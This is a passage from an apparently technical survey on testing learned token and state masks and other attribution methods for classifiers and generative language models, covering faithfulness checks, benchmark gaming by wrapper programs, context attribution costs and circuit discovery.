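| Share of kept edges left | Question answering, accuracy | Role labeling with LSTM, F1 | Role labeling, graph layers only, F1 |
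|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58.6 | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| 75% | 55.2 | 83.1 | 74.4 |
| 50% | 52.8 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| 25% | 47.7 | 68.9 | 58.9 |
| 0% | 45.2 | 63.8 | 56.5 |

Removing a random quarter of the kept edges lowers the score by 3.4 to 8.7 points. In the last column, this drop is a third of the difference between having all the kept edges and having none. The masks therefore contain few unnecessary edges. However, all the smaller sets are subsets of the learned mask, so the test doesn't rule out that a different set of the same size as the mask would work equally well.

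### Removing what the mask kept

The third check tests whether the kept parts were necessary, which the degradation test for images does tile by tile. A mask trained to be sufficient can fail this check without being wrong. If the evidence is redundant, as with "great" and "fun", the failure reveals redundancy that the reader should know about.

Benchmarks for text score these two checks as sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the model's original confidence minus its confidence when it receives only the highlighted tokens, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the original confidence minus the confidence when the model receives the text without those tokens, so higher is better.

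Schulz and colleagues also used a test called sensitivity-n, which removes n randomly chosen pixels, adds up their attribution scores, and records how far the classifier's score falls. The test repeats this 100 times per image and computes the correlation between the summed attributions and the falls in score. When they removed single pixels, every method scored in the lowest tenth of the scale, and the methods were hard to tell apart. When they removed 8×8 tiles, the information bottleneck at β = 10/k did best on both networks once more than about 2,000 pixels were missing. For small removals, a simple method did best. It blanks out one 8×8 tile at a time and uses the fall in the classifier's score as the attribution. It scored perfectly because the test measures the same quantity.

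### An invented example

In this invented example, a bank's classifier labels customer messages "routine" or "urgent". A learned mask keeps 5 of the 50 tokens in each message. A researcher tests it on 1,000 new messages, 900 of which the classifier labels routine. The table shows how many messages keep their original label.

| What the classifier receives | Routine (900) | Urgent (100) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
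| The 5 tokens in the mask | 900 | 60 | 96.0% |
| 5 random tokens | 900 | 25 | 92.5% |
| No tokens, only replacement vectors | 900 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Everything except the 5 tokens in the mask | 900 | 50 | 95.0% |
| Everything except 5 random tokens | 900 | 96 | 99.6% |

The mask passes the first check, with 96% of labels unchanged, but random tokens reach 92.5% and an empty message reaches 90%. The split by label shows that the classifier returns "routine" for any nearly empty input, so a routine message gets the same label whichever tokens the mask keeps. Removing those tokens doesn't change the label either, so the words highlighted in routine messages don't explain the classifier's decision.

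The mask is informative for urgent messages. Keeping only its tokens preserves the label for 60 of the 100 urgent messages, compared with 25 when random tokens are kept. Removing its tokens changes 50 labels, compared with 4 when random tokens are removed. The mask still fails on 40 urgent messages, which is not apparent from the overall figure of 96%.

The classifier probably labels empty messages "routine" for one of two reasons. The replacement vector may push it toward that label, or "routine" may be its default for any message without signs of urgency. The researcher can check by repeating the test with another kind of replacement, such as blocking attention to the dropped positions. If empty messages no longer come out as "routine", the vector probably caused the label, and the researcher should train the mask again with a different vector. If they still do, the label probably depends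 on the absence of urgent words, which no selection of words from the message can express.

### Agreement between seeds

Over five seeds, DiffMask's scores have standard deviations of 0.05 for inputs and 0.03 for hidden states, which are small on a scale from 0 to 1. But if these are averages over tokens, some tokens' scores could still change a lot between runs. An average of 0.05 could mean that every score varies slightly, or that one token in ten is kept (1) in two runs and dropped (0) in three while the rest never change.

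Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured agreement on each edge over five seeds with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance matters for sparse masks. Two unrelated masks that each keep 4% of the edges agree on 92% of them, because both drop nearly everything. GraphMask's chance-corrected agreement (κ) was 0.65 for question answering, 0.79 for role labeling with the LSTM and 0.74 for role labeling without it.

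If every run keeps the same share p of the edges and the agreement score between runs is κ, another run drops a fraction (1 − κ)(1 − p) of the edges that one run keeps. Despite the high agreement that Schlichtkrull and colleagues report, this fraction is 26% for question answering, where p is 0.27, and about 20% and 22% for the role-labeling networks. Removing a random quarter of the kept edges hurts accuracy, so the edges that differ between runs are probably substitutes for one another. A researcher could display only the edges that all five runs keep, but should then check that this smaller set still preserves the output.

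The five runs use different random seeds for the mask predictor, while the model stays the same. Agreement between the runs can't reveal an error built into the method. If omitting a branch feature is the best solution under the penalty, all five runs may omit it.

### Randomizing the model's weights

An explanation of a trained model should change when someone destroys what the model has learned. Schulz and colleagues replaced the weights of their image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the last layer and continuing down until every layer was random. They compared the new heatmaps with the originals using structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images. Randomizing only the final layer lowered the similarity by about 0.4 for the information bottleneck fitted to each image, and by more for integrated gradients.

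The result for the Readout Bottleneck has limited value, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't retrain the readout network after randomizing the classifier. That network was trained on the original activations, so its heatmaps may change when the activations become meaningless, whether or not the original heatmaps were faithful. DiffMask's predictors also read hidden states, so a fair test would require retraining them on the randomized model.

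A heatmap that changes when the classifier is randomized would be weak evidence that the mask is right. A randomized classifier may give nearly the same output for every input. DiffMask can then drop almost everything, which changes its heatmap completely. The change should also be larger than the difference between two runs on the intact model, because random noise in fitting makes masks vary from run to run.

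Sarpong and Commey call the weight-randomization test necessary but not sufficient. In a companion test they describe, the researcher trains the model on shuffled labels and checks that the attributions change. They also warn that the outcome depends on the implementation, the architecture and the data. Results differ, for example, for layer-wise relevance propagation, which sends scores back from the output one layer at a time. One version passes the weight test in the results they cite, but Schulz and colleagues found that its heatmaps stayed similar even with a large share of the weights randomized.

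### Planting the answer

The counting task and the star graphs provide a correct attribution because their designers knew what the model had to use. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar test for ordinary text. A researcher adds an artificial shortcut to the training data, such as a rare word that appears only in positive reviews. After training, the researcher confirms that the model relies on the word, for example by inserting it into negative reviews and checking that the predicted label changes. A good attribution method should then rank the word near the top.

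This is the only check in the list that directly tests what the model used. But a single decisive word is easy to find, and a method that finds it may still fail when the evidence is spread over a paragraph.

The planted evidence can also be the absence of a word. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared pairs of texts that differed in a known way. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their attribution methods scored 0.792 for inserted sentiment words and 0.520 for deleted words. They tested Shapley-based scores and similar methods rather than learned masks, but a mask over tokens is even more limited because it has no gate for a word that isn't in the text.

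*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses the opposite setup, with models that should not connect the class with any particular word or position. If a method still favors certain words or positions, the bias comes from the method. The paper also tests whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness can identify such a method as unfaithful. Its hypothesis is that this will be difficult when the model relies on no specific signal.

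Testing masks on grammar takes less work than planting. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) released real sentences annotated for subject-verb agreement, where the subject determines the form of the verb, so the annotations show which word a model should use. If the model instead guesses from a nearby noun, a faithful mask will look wrong, so these sentences work best after a separate test that the model follows the subject.

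### The out-of-distribution objection

Every check that drops tokens gives the model an input with gaps or replacement vectors. This input may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. The usual objection is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because evidence was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues trace this objection to earlier work by Hooker and colleagues.

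Hase and colleagues consider this version too weak. For a single trained model, replacing the tokens clearly caused the prediction to change. Including masked inputs in the training data would have produced a different model.

Hase and colleagues argue that explanations built from a model's output on masked inputs partly reflect its random starting weights and training settings, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

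The argument is convincing, though its strength depends on what replaces the masked parts. BERT's pretraining included the mask token, for instance, but not DiffMask's learned vector. The argument also gives a reason for a stronger seed test, which is to train the classifier itself several times and check whether the masks for the same sentence agree. If the classifiers agree on full sentences but their masks differ, some of the difference may come from random variation in training.

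Their remedy is to train on extra copies of the data, each keeping its original label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This reduced accuracy only slightly but changed the explanation scores a great deal. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing the tokens found by random search lowered the classifier's confidence by 55.78 points before the change in training and by 31.62 points after it. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, keeping only the selected tokens raised confidence slightly before the change but lowered it by 15.38 points afterward.

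Hase and colleagues conclude that subsets that push a classifier's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the inputs are unfamiliar to it. They warn that seeming easier to explain is not a good reason to prefer the ordinary classifier. They also tried training on masks from real explanation methods instead of random masks, but this took a lot of computation, and the resulting scores were sometimes similar to those of ordinary classifiers.

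### What retraining does to the claim

A mask for the retrained classifier doesn't explain the old one, even if both are equally accurate, since two classifiers can give the same labels for different reasons. Training on masked copies probably also changes which words matter, because it rewards a classifier for using several redundant clues when any one of them may be masked. This isn't a problem if the retrained classifier is the one in use, but its masks don't explain a decision the old classifier already made, such as rejecting someone's loan application.

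*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* raises the same objection to remove-and-retrain. This test deletes the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what remains, and checks whether accuracy falls more than it does after random deletions. Hase and colleagues similarly argue that EVAL-X may not reflect how the original classifier works.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that favors training on masked inputs. It counts an attribution as faithful only if the scores predict the effects of a set of interventions within some tolerance and the model's training covered those interventions. The paper concludes that perturbation methods fail the second condition because their replacement values are out of distribution. By this standard, DiffMask can't be faithful to an ordinary classifier, however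 well its masks preserve the output. That seems too strict for explaining a model already in use, but reasonable for a model that is about to be trained.

Another response is to take the replacements from real inputs. *Matryoshka attribution* uses a benchmark that pairs each input with a counterfactual input that has a different correct answer. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring internal parts unchanged, replaces the rest with their values from the counterfactual input, and measures how much of the model's preference for the original answer remains. Each replacement is a value the model produces on a real input, although the mixture of values from two inputs may still be unusual.

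### Gradients against a local search

Hase and colleagues also asked how well gradient-trained masks do on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their own method, Parallel Local Search, uses no gradients and starts from ten random subsets of the right size. At each step it usually swaps one kept token for a dropped one, runs the classifier, and accepts the swap only if the score improves. It never tests the same subset twice. It takes 100 steps from each starting subset, so it has the same limit of 1,000 model runs as Gradient Search, which fits random gates to one input.

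The table shows the results for classifiers trained on masked copies, in points of confidence.

| Dataset | Sufficiency, gradients | Sufficiency, local search | Comprehensiveness, gradients | Comprehensiveness, local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 33.98 | 14.16 | 49.36 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ | 1.65 | −3.52 | 17.65 | 47.80 |
| Evidence Inference | −7.56 | −20.33 | 18.07 | 38.71 |
| FEVER | 2.63 | −3.66 | 11.44 | 24.07 |
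| MultiRC | −0.73 | −9.77 | 11.41 | 26.96 |

Local search did best in every comparison, and Gradient Search did worse than random search in all of them. Local search is therefore the better choice for finding a small sufficient subset of one input.

Such a subset may still not be the right explanation. The search optimizes the same quantity that the table reports, and De Cao and colleagues objected to erasure on the grounds that this quantity leads to hindsight bias. Hase and colleagues answer that an unsatisfying optimum is the fault of the objective, not the search. They think researchers should first define what it means for a model to use a feature and then search for explanations that fit the definition.

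This is a fair criticism of DiffMask, which restricts what its predictor can read instead of stating such a definition. But until someone supplies that definition, a better search will only find the wrong subset more reliably in cases like the counting task. Hase and colleagues also report, without numbers, that a trained mask predictor did "far worse" in early experiments. We should expect a predictor that has to work without knowing the output to score worse on these measures.

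### Gaming the benchmarks

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows that a high score can mean little. In its 2023 experiments, a second program wraps an ordinary classifier and recognizes which of three kinds of input it has received. It returns the classifier's normal output for a complete text, 100% confidence in the label for the highlighted tokens alone, and 0% confidence for the text without those tokens.

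With attention weights as the explanation, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the highlighted words or the predictions on complete reviews. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, it raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.10 to 0.75. LIME scored 0.31 there without the wrapper.

The trick requires control over the classifier. DiffMask's results come from a frozen model, so the trick is no reason to suspect that anyone inflated them. But it does make comparing scores between different models unreliable, because the score depends on outputs for inputs that never occur in normal use. Comparing two masks on the same frozen model is more reliable.

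The same paper found two ways to pass the EVAL-X test with selections that encode the label:

- For a review that the classifier calls positive, pick the words that occur much more often in positive reviews than in negative ones. With ten words, EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate, and with 100 it was 92.4%, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. With one word it was only 61.5% accurate, so the test would have caught that version.
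- Query EVAL-X itself, and pick any single word for which it returns the desired label. Without access to EVAL-X, train several copies and let them vote. With 50 words per review, this reached 83.0%, within the paper's cutoff of a 10-point fall.

Words typical of positive reviews are real evidence for a positive label, so the first trick is less damaging to EVAL-X than it seems. But the selector's only information about the classifier was its answer, so the words it chose can't show how the classifier reached that answer. EVAL-X can therefore test whether a selection supports a label, but it can't identify what the model used.

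Removal scores remain common. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 40 comparisons in one set of tests on two language models, with an average improvement of 11%. Both metrics used in the comparisons rely on the assumption that removing important input makes the original output less likely. If that assumption fails for a model, it fails in every comparison on that model, so the 40 wins are much weaker evidence than 40 independent confirmations. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that popular metrics correlate only weakly, and that a method ranked first on one metric often ranks last on another. They recommend using several different metrics and reporting where the results conflict.

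## Applying learned masks to generative language models

The classifiers that De Cao and colleagues explained return one distribution, over a few labels or over the places where an answer can start and end. A generative language model returns a distribution over its whole vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again. Before fitting a mask, a researcher must decide which part of this output it should preserve.

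### Choosing the output to preserve

The simplest target is the probability of one token. Suppose a prompt contains the passage about the Broncos and asks where they practiced, and the model's next token is "Stanford". A mask that preserves this token's probability must keep both whatever makes the model write a place name and whatever favors Stanford over the hotel.

*Matryoshka attribution* isolates a model's preference for one token over another by taking the difference between their logits, the scores that the model computes before turning them into probabilities. If "Stanford" has a logit of 12 and "Santa", the start of the hotel's name, has 9, then "Stanford" is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely. A mask that lowers both logits by 8 leaves the difference at 3, but a third token may then be the most likely, so it's worth checking the top token too. The difference has no upper limit, so a masked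 model can show a stronger preference than the full model.

Preserving the full next-token distribution, as DiffMask does, avoids both problems. But the same answer can begin with "Stanford", "The" or "They", so the mask may keep words that affect only the phrasing. The choice of target also matters for gradient scores. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) derives separate scores for a single logit, the full distribution and the model's uncertainty. Two scores based on the distribution beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

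For a whole response y, the usual target is the sum

F = Σₜ ln p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The response stays fixed, so the model can score all its tokens in one forward pass. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also explains single statements by summing over only that statement's tokens.

A margin on F is harder to set than DiffMask's margin on KL. If a mask lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.05 nats, the log-probability of a 200-token response falls by 10 nats, making the response about 22,000 times less likely even though no single token has changed much. Averaging over tokens can hide a large change in a single token, because a fall of 5 nats on the one token that gives the answer lowers the average by only 0.025 nats. A limit on the largest change at any position would catch that case.

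### When the response already contains the answer

Suppose the model writes "They practiced at Stanford. The answer is Stanford." If the target is the second "Stanford", a mask can drop the whole passage, because the model can copy the word from its own first sentence. The mask is correct about that token, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

Scoring the whole response helps here, since the first "Stanford" still depends on the passage. Another option is to treat the generated text as part of the input. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) did this in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. They scored the sentences of its intermediate reasoning by their influence on the final response.

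*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* traces the influence back to the prompt. Its graph gives each generated token a set of incoming shares that add up to 1, and it multiplies the shares along each path. Suppose the final "Stanford" gets 0.8 from the first "Stanford" and 0.2 from the question, and the first gets 0.7 from the passage and 0.3 from the question. The passage then receives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the question 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. Attributing the final token directly to the prompt would give the passage nothing. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), FlashTrace does something similar for spans of output, for a limited number of steps.

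### Three ways to drop a prompt token

A researcher can mask a token by replacing its vector, deleting it so that later tokens move up, or blocking attention to its position. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces tokens with the end-of-text token. ContextCite deletes them. Its successor AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, blocks attention to them in every layer and head.

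In an invented prompt, a user lists "red green blue gold" and asks for the third color. The model answers "blue". Dropping "red" can have different effects.

| Method | What the model receives | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | A placeholder, then green, blue, gold | Blue |
| Delete and shift | Green, blue, gold | Gold |
| Block attention | Green, blue, gold in places 2 to 4 | Blue if the model goes by position, gold if it counts visible words |

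A learned mask could drop "red" if a placeholder replaced it, but would have to keep "red" if dropping it meant deleting it. The word matters only because it occupies a position, and the placeholder fills that position just as well.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows that blocking a token in every layer gives the same result as deleting it while the other tokens keep their original positions. Ordinary deletion also closes the gap. In models such as Llama, where attention depends on the distance between tokens, this moves the text before the gap closer to the text after it. The shift is tiny for one word but may not be for a 300-token paragraph.

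Liaw and colleagues also make the block continuous. With a gate zⱼ for each token, an attention head outputs

Σⱼ zⱼ e^(aⱼ) uⱼ / Σⱼ zⱼ e^(aⱼ),

where aⱼ is the attention score of token j and uⱼ is the vector the head reads from it. This looks like a good place for Hard Concrete gates, since it needs no replacement vector that could carry the answer. Exact zeros still matter, though. If a token receives 99.9% of a head's attention, a gate of 0.01 reduces its share only to 90.9%.

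### The cost for a prompt of 1,000 tokens

The table shows the number of language model runs. The 500 steps for a fitted mask are again an assumption, and so is the predictor's single pass over as many examples as De Cao and colleagues used for question answering.

| Method | Training | Each response |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | None | 1,001 forward |
| Mask fitted to one response | None | About 500 forward, 500 backward |
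| DiffMask-style predictor, one layer | About 173,000 forward, 87,000 backward | 1 forward, plus 1 to check the mask |
| AT2 | About 64,000 forward | Less than half a forward pass |

If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb, fitting a mask takes as much as about 1,500 forward passes, which is more than leave-one-out needs. If the input grows to 10,000 tokens, leave-one-out needs ten times as many runs, but fitting a mask may not need more steps. Including training, AT2 uses less total compute than leave-one-out after about 64 responses, and less than fitted masks after about 43.

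Prompt length also affects how a learned mask should be initialized. At DiffMask's starting value of γ = 5, a random mask over 1,000 tokens drops about five of them and has a less than 1% chance of keeping them all. Starting at γ = 8 raises that chance to 78%. Gating sentences instead of tokens would avoid most of the problem and reduce the compute needed for every method in the table except AT2 and the trained predictor.

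Leave-one-out can take much less computation than the table suggests. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) reuse the computation for the text before each removed part, which halves the work in theory and made leave-one-out 1.6 times faster in practice. They also score whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. With ten paragraphs of 100 tokens each, keeping two and scoring their tokens would mean processing roughly 50,000 tokens instead of a million. Finally, they use a small model in place of a large one. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one.

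Together, these shortcuts made the computation more than 300 times faster. But the small model's scores are unreliable for passages that the two models process differently.

### Masks and attention weights fitted to one response

*JoPA* (2024) learns a mask over the prompt to find the k tokens whose joint removal most changes the probability of the generated text. It therefore targets a necessary set of tokens rather than a sufficient one, as DiffMask does. Removing tokens jointly lets it find pairs such as "great" and "fun", which leave-one-out misses.

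Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, fit one number αᵢ to each prompt token and add it to the token's attention scores in every head and layer. Their method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), minimizes

−ln p(target token) + λ · Σᵢ sigmoid(αᵢ).

Adding α to an attention score multiplies the token's weight by e^α before the head rescales its weights, so ABO can amplify a token but never remove it. A high ABO score means that more attention to the token makes the output more likely, not that the model would still produce the output without the other tokens.

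Subtracting the same amount from every αᵢ also moves the penalty, as printed, toward zero while leaving all attention weights unchanged. The loss therefore determines at most the differences between the tokens' αᵢ values, and the starting values and number of steps probably affect the scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs.

ABO was tested by hiding a made-up password in irrelevant text and asking the model for it. The table shows the percentage of the total score assigned to the system prompt, the password sentence and the question.

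| Model and prompt length | Equal scores | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, 1,000 tokens | 7.50 | 21.15 | 41.75 |
| Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | 7.20 | 20.43 | 45.34 |
| Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens | 0.72 | 5.59 | 15.43 |

This measure exaggerates the collapse that Zhang and colleagues report for existing methods on long prompts, because thousands of tiny scores on irrelevant tokens add up even when the relevant tokens rank first. At 10,000 tokens, the average relevant token still scored about 8 times as high as the average irrelevant one with AT2, and about 25 times as high with ABO. ABO also did better in a test that depends only on the ranking. When Qwen3-14B answered questions using only the top 5% of tokens, it was right 51.2% of the time with the tokens ABO chose and 36.2% with those AT2 chose.

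### Estimating the effects of removal

Most current work on context attribution, which traces a response to parts of the supplied text, does not learn a mask. ContextCite keeps each sentence with probability one half, records the probability of the original response, and repeats this with other random subsets. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response from which sentences were present, and uses the coefficients as attribution scores. A penalty sets most of them to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

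Averaging over random subsets gives redundant evidence some credit. In the made-up classifier that returns 0.98 if the input contains "great" or "fun" and 0.50 otherwise, removing "great" matters only when "fun" is also missing, which happens half the time. Without the penalty, and with probabilities instead of log-odds, each word would score 0.48 / 2 = 0.24 rather than the zero it gets from leave-one-out.

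AT2 predicts the same effects without new removals for each response. It sums the attention from the response to a source, weighting each attention head by a learned coefficient. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained these coefficients on 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each. Its scores were about as good as those from a linear model fitted to each response with many removals, and training on general instructions worked about as well as training on the task. AT2 is amortized, like DiffMask, but it reads attention from every layer, so it can't show what the model had computed by a given layer.

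The sketching method that Liaw and colleagues developed estimates leave-one-out effects for all tokens together. It treats the response's log-probability as a smooth function of the continuous attention gates and expands it around the full prompt:

1. One backward pass gives the first-order effect of every token.
2. Derivatives along random directions estimate the higher-order terms.
3. Direct removal gives exact values for the few tokens whose estimates are least certain.

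If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, the number of calls needed to reach an error of ε grows as √ln(1/ε) / ε and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. For ε = 0.01, that is 215 times an unspecified constant, and each call takes more computation than an ordinary pass. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method with the same kind of access can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor.

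In the experiment, Llama-3.2-1B received 12 short texts and a question about one of them. Removing that text lowered the log-probability of the answer the most. The researchers computed the effect of that removal exactly and used sketches only for the other 11, so this was a weak test of how well sketches measure important evidence. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that testing all 12 removals directly might have been faster.

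DeltaTrace instead divides a single removal effect among the tokens under study. It runs the model once on the full prompt and once with all of those tokens replaced, then traces the difference in F back through the network in one reverse pass. The scores can be negative, and they add up to the measured difference. When two quantities change together, the method assigns half of their joint effect to each, so it splits credit between redundant words by convention.

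On Qwen3-8B, Liang and colleagues' method, DeltaTrace, had the best result on 10 of 13 tasks in a test that removes the highest-scoring tokens first. Across four tasks that require following variable assignments, it found 87.75% of the marked evidence, compared with 76.57% for FlashTrace. DeltaTrace did worse than FlashTrace in the removal test when the prompt asked for several items at once.

### Without access to the model's internals

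Learned masks need gradients, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide. The method in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) needs only output probabilities. To score a token, it compares the probability of the response given the full prompt with the average probability over every token that could fill that position, weighted by how well each fits the context. For a 1,000-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, this would take 100 million evaluations, so a practical version has to restrict the candidates. A token that is almost certain given its context scores near zero, even if the response depends on it.

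*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method that needs only the text of a model's responses. It swaps a token for its nearest neighbors in meaning, samples several responses to each version of the prompt, and tests whether the responses differ by more than chance. In one example, the answer to a legal question depended on the person's name. With three neighbors per token and 20 samples each, a 1,000-token prompt would require 60,000 generated responses, so the method suits short prompts.

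Both methods estimate sensitivity without learning a mask. The second also doesn't measure the effect of removing a word. If "excellent" replaces "great" and the response stays the same, "great" gets a low score, even though deleting it might have changed the response.

### Repeating the layer-by-layer analysis

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of DiffMask's layer-by-layer analysis on a current large language model. *Matryoshka attribution* trained masks on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but the masks covered model components. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does a related analysis, without a learned mask, on LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked tokens. It hides parts of the input until the model no longer gives the answer, then restores hidden states one at a time to find the layers and positions that recover it. This can miss two states that recover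 the answer only when restored together.

DiffMask's predictor computes each gate from the states at the token's own position. In BERT, those states can depend on the whole text, but in a model that generates text from left to right, they depend only on that token and earlier ones. If the question follows the passage, the states at the passage's tokens can't reflect the question at any layer, so the predictor would have to keep every plausible answer. To use the predictor with such a model, a researcher would need to put the question first or let the predictor also use the last prompt token's state at the same layer.

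Masking hidden states would be simpler in a generative language model than in BERT. A state at an earlier position can affect the next token only through attention in higher layers, so blocking that attention removes the state's effect without a replacement vector. The position that produces the output has to stay unmasked. The study should also start with questions that the model answers immediately, because text generated before the answer could already contain it.

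Model size is not a serious obstacle. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a predictor with 192 hidden units would have about 1.6 million weights. Training 33 predictors on 10,000 prompts would take 330,000 masked forward and backward passes, about 15 times the compute needed to train AT2.

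## How masking states differs from finding circuits of components

Token masks and state masks show where the information behind an output was, but not which parts of the network processed it. Researchers who study circuits look for those parts. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads and the connections between them, that suffices for a behavior across many inputs. Both approaches involve removing parts of the computation, often with learned gates, so their results are easy to confuse.

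### One prompt, three results

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave a higher probability to the correct name than to the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

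The token mask and state map described here are illustrations inferred from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, not results from running DiffMask.

A token mask fitted to this prompt alone might keep "Mary", "gave" and the final "to", and drop both occurrences of "John". With one name left, the model could still answer "Mary". That mask would show hindsight bias, because the model uses the repetition of "John" to rule that name out. A mask predictor trained on many prompts would probably keep every name, because GPT-2 reads from left to right and its state at "Mary" can't indicate which name will come up again.

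A state map would be a grid of 14 positions by 12 layers. Its scores would probably be high for "Mary" up to about layer 10, for the second "John" in the middle layers, and for the final "to" from the middle layers upward. After the last layer, only the state at "to" can matter, because the model predicts the next word from it.

The circuit contains 26 attention heads, which Wang and colleagues sorted into seven classes.

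| Class of heads | Position | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" from the position before |
| Duplicate token | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction | The second "John" | Signal the repetition by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | The final "to" | Read that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
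| Name mover | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | The final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | The final "to" | Copy "Mary" if the regular name movers are missing |

The three results differ in more than their format.

| | Token mask | State map | Circuit of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit gated | One token's input vector | The whole state at one position after one layer | One head's output at one position |
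| Mask | Predicted for each prompt | Predicted for each prompt | Fixed for the whole task |
| Replacement value | One learned vector | One learned vector per layer | The head's average over prompts with three unrelated names |
| Claim supported | The output survives without the dropped tokens | The output survives without the information in the dropped states | These heads are enough for the behavior across many prompts |

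The replacement value affects what counts as part of the explanation. An average over prompts with three unrelated names removes information about which name occurs twice but preserves the fact that a name belongs at a certain position. A head that only signals that a name should come next can therefore fall outside the circuit. DiffMask's learned vector removes both kinds of information, so the state map would have to keep the state that this head writes to.

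The circuit's 26 heads are enough for the task only when the MLPs, the blocks that process each position separately, are in place. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact. When they instead knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### One circuit for a whole dataset

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, working backward from the output. Automatic methods search over connections. ACDC, for example, tries removing each connection and leaves it out if the removal raises the average KL divergence by less than a threshold. Other methods learn gates. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) lists Edge Pruning, which gates connections, and DiscoGP, which also gates individual weights.

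These gates are learned from a whole dataset rather than a single prompt. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), for example, fitted Edge Pruning to all 13,000 examples in its discovery set. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the standard procedure rests on the unstated assumption that a single mechanism implements the task. If the model used one mechanism for half of the prompts and another for the rest, a single circuit would have to include both or describe half of the prompts badly.

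The search for a circuit also starts from scratch for each new behavior. *MechRL* (2026) describes circuit discovery as automated "but not amortised", and trains an agent to remove connections in the hope that what it learns will carry over to new behaviors. DiffMask amortizes across inputs rather than behaviors, using one predictor for many inputs to the same task.

Most automatic methods also make a single decision about each connection for all token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors that can result. First, a connection that scores 100 at one position and −95 at another looks unimportant because its scores sum to 5. Second, a connection with a small score at every position can outrank one that is decisive at a single position.

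They measured both errors on GPT-2 small with the Mary-and-John task. Letting scores with opposite signs cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while using different samples of the data changed only 3.9%. Ranking connections by their largest score at any position, rather than by the sum of absolute scores, changed 17.5%. On a year-completion task, their position-aware circuits were about as faithful as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

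Keeping positions separate doesn't always make a difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared attribution scores between different bands of inputs. The similarity was 0.948 to 0.987 with scores summed over positions, and 0.949 to 0.982 with positions kept separate.

### Where information sits and what computed it

A state map can't show which component computed the information because a state is the sum of many components' outputs. Each attention layer in GPT-2 small adds the outputs of 12 heads to the state at a position, and the MLP then adds its own. After ten layers, the state at "to" is the sum of the input vector, 120 head outputs and 10 MLP outputs. DiffMask puts one gate on the total, so a high score could come from any of these 131 terms.

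Terms can also partly cancel. Suppose the name movers raise the score of "Mary" by 4 and the negative name movers lower it by 1. The state then favors "Mary" by 3, just as it would if a single head had added 3. The mask could give both cases the same gate, so only a component search could distinguish them.

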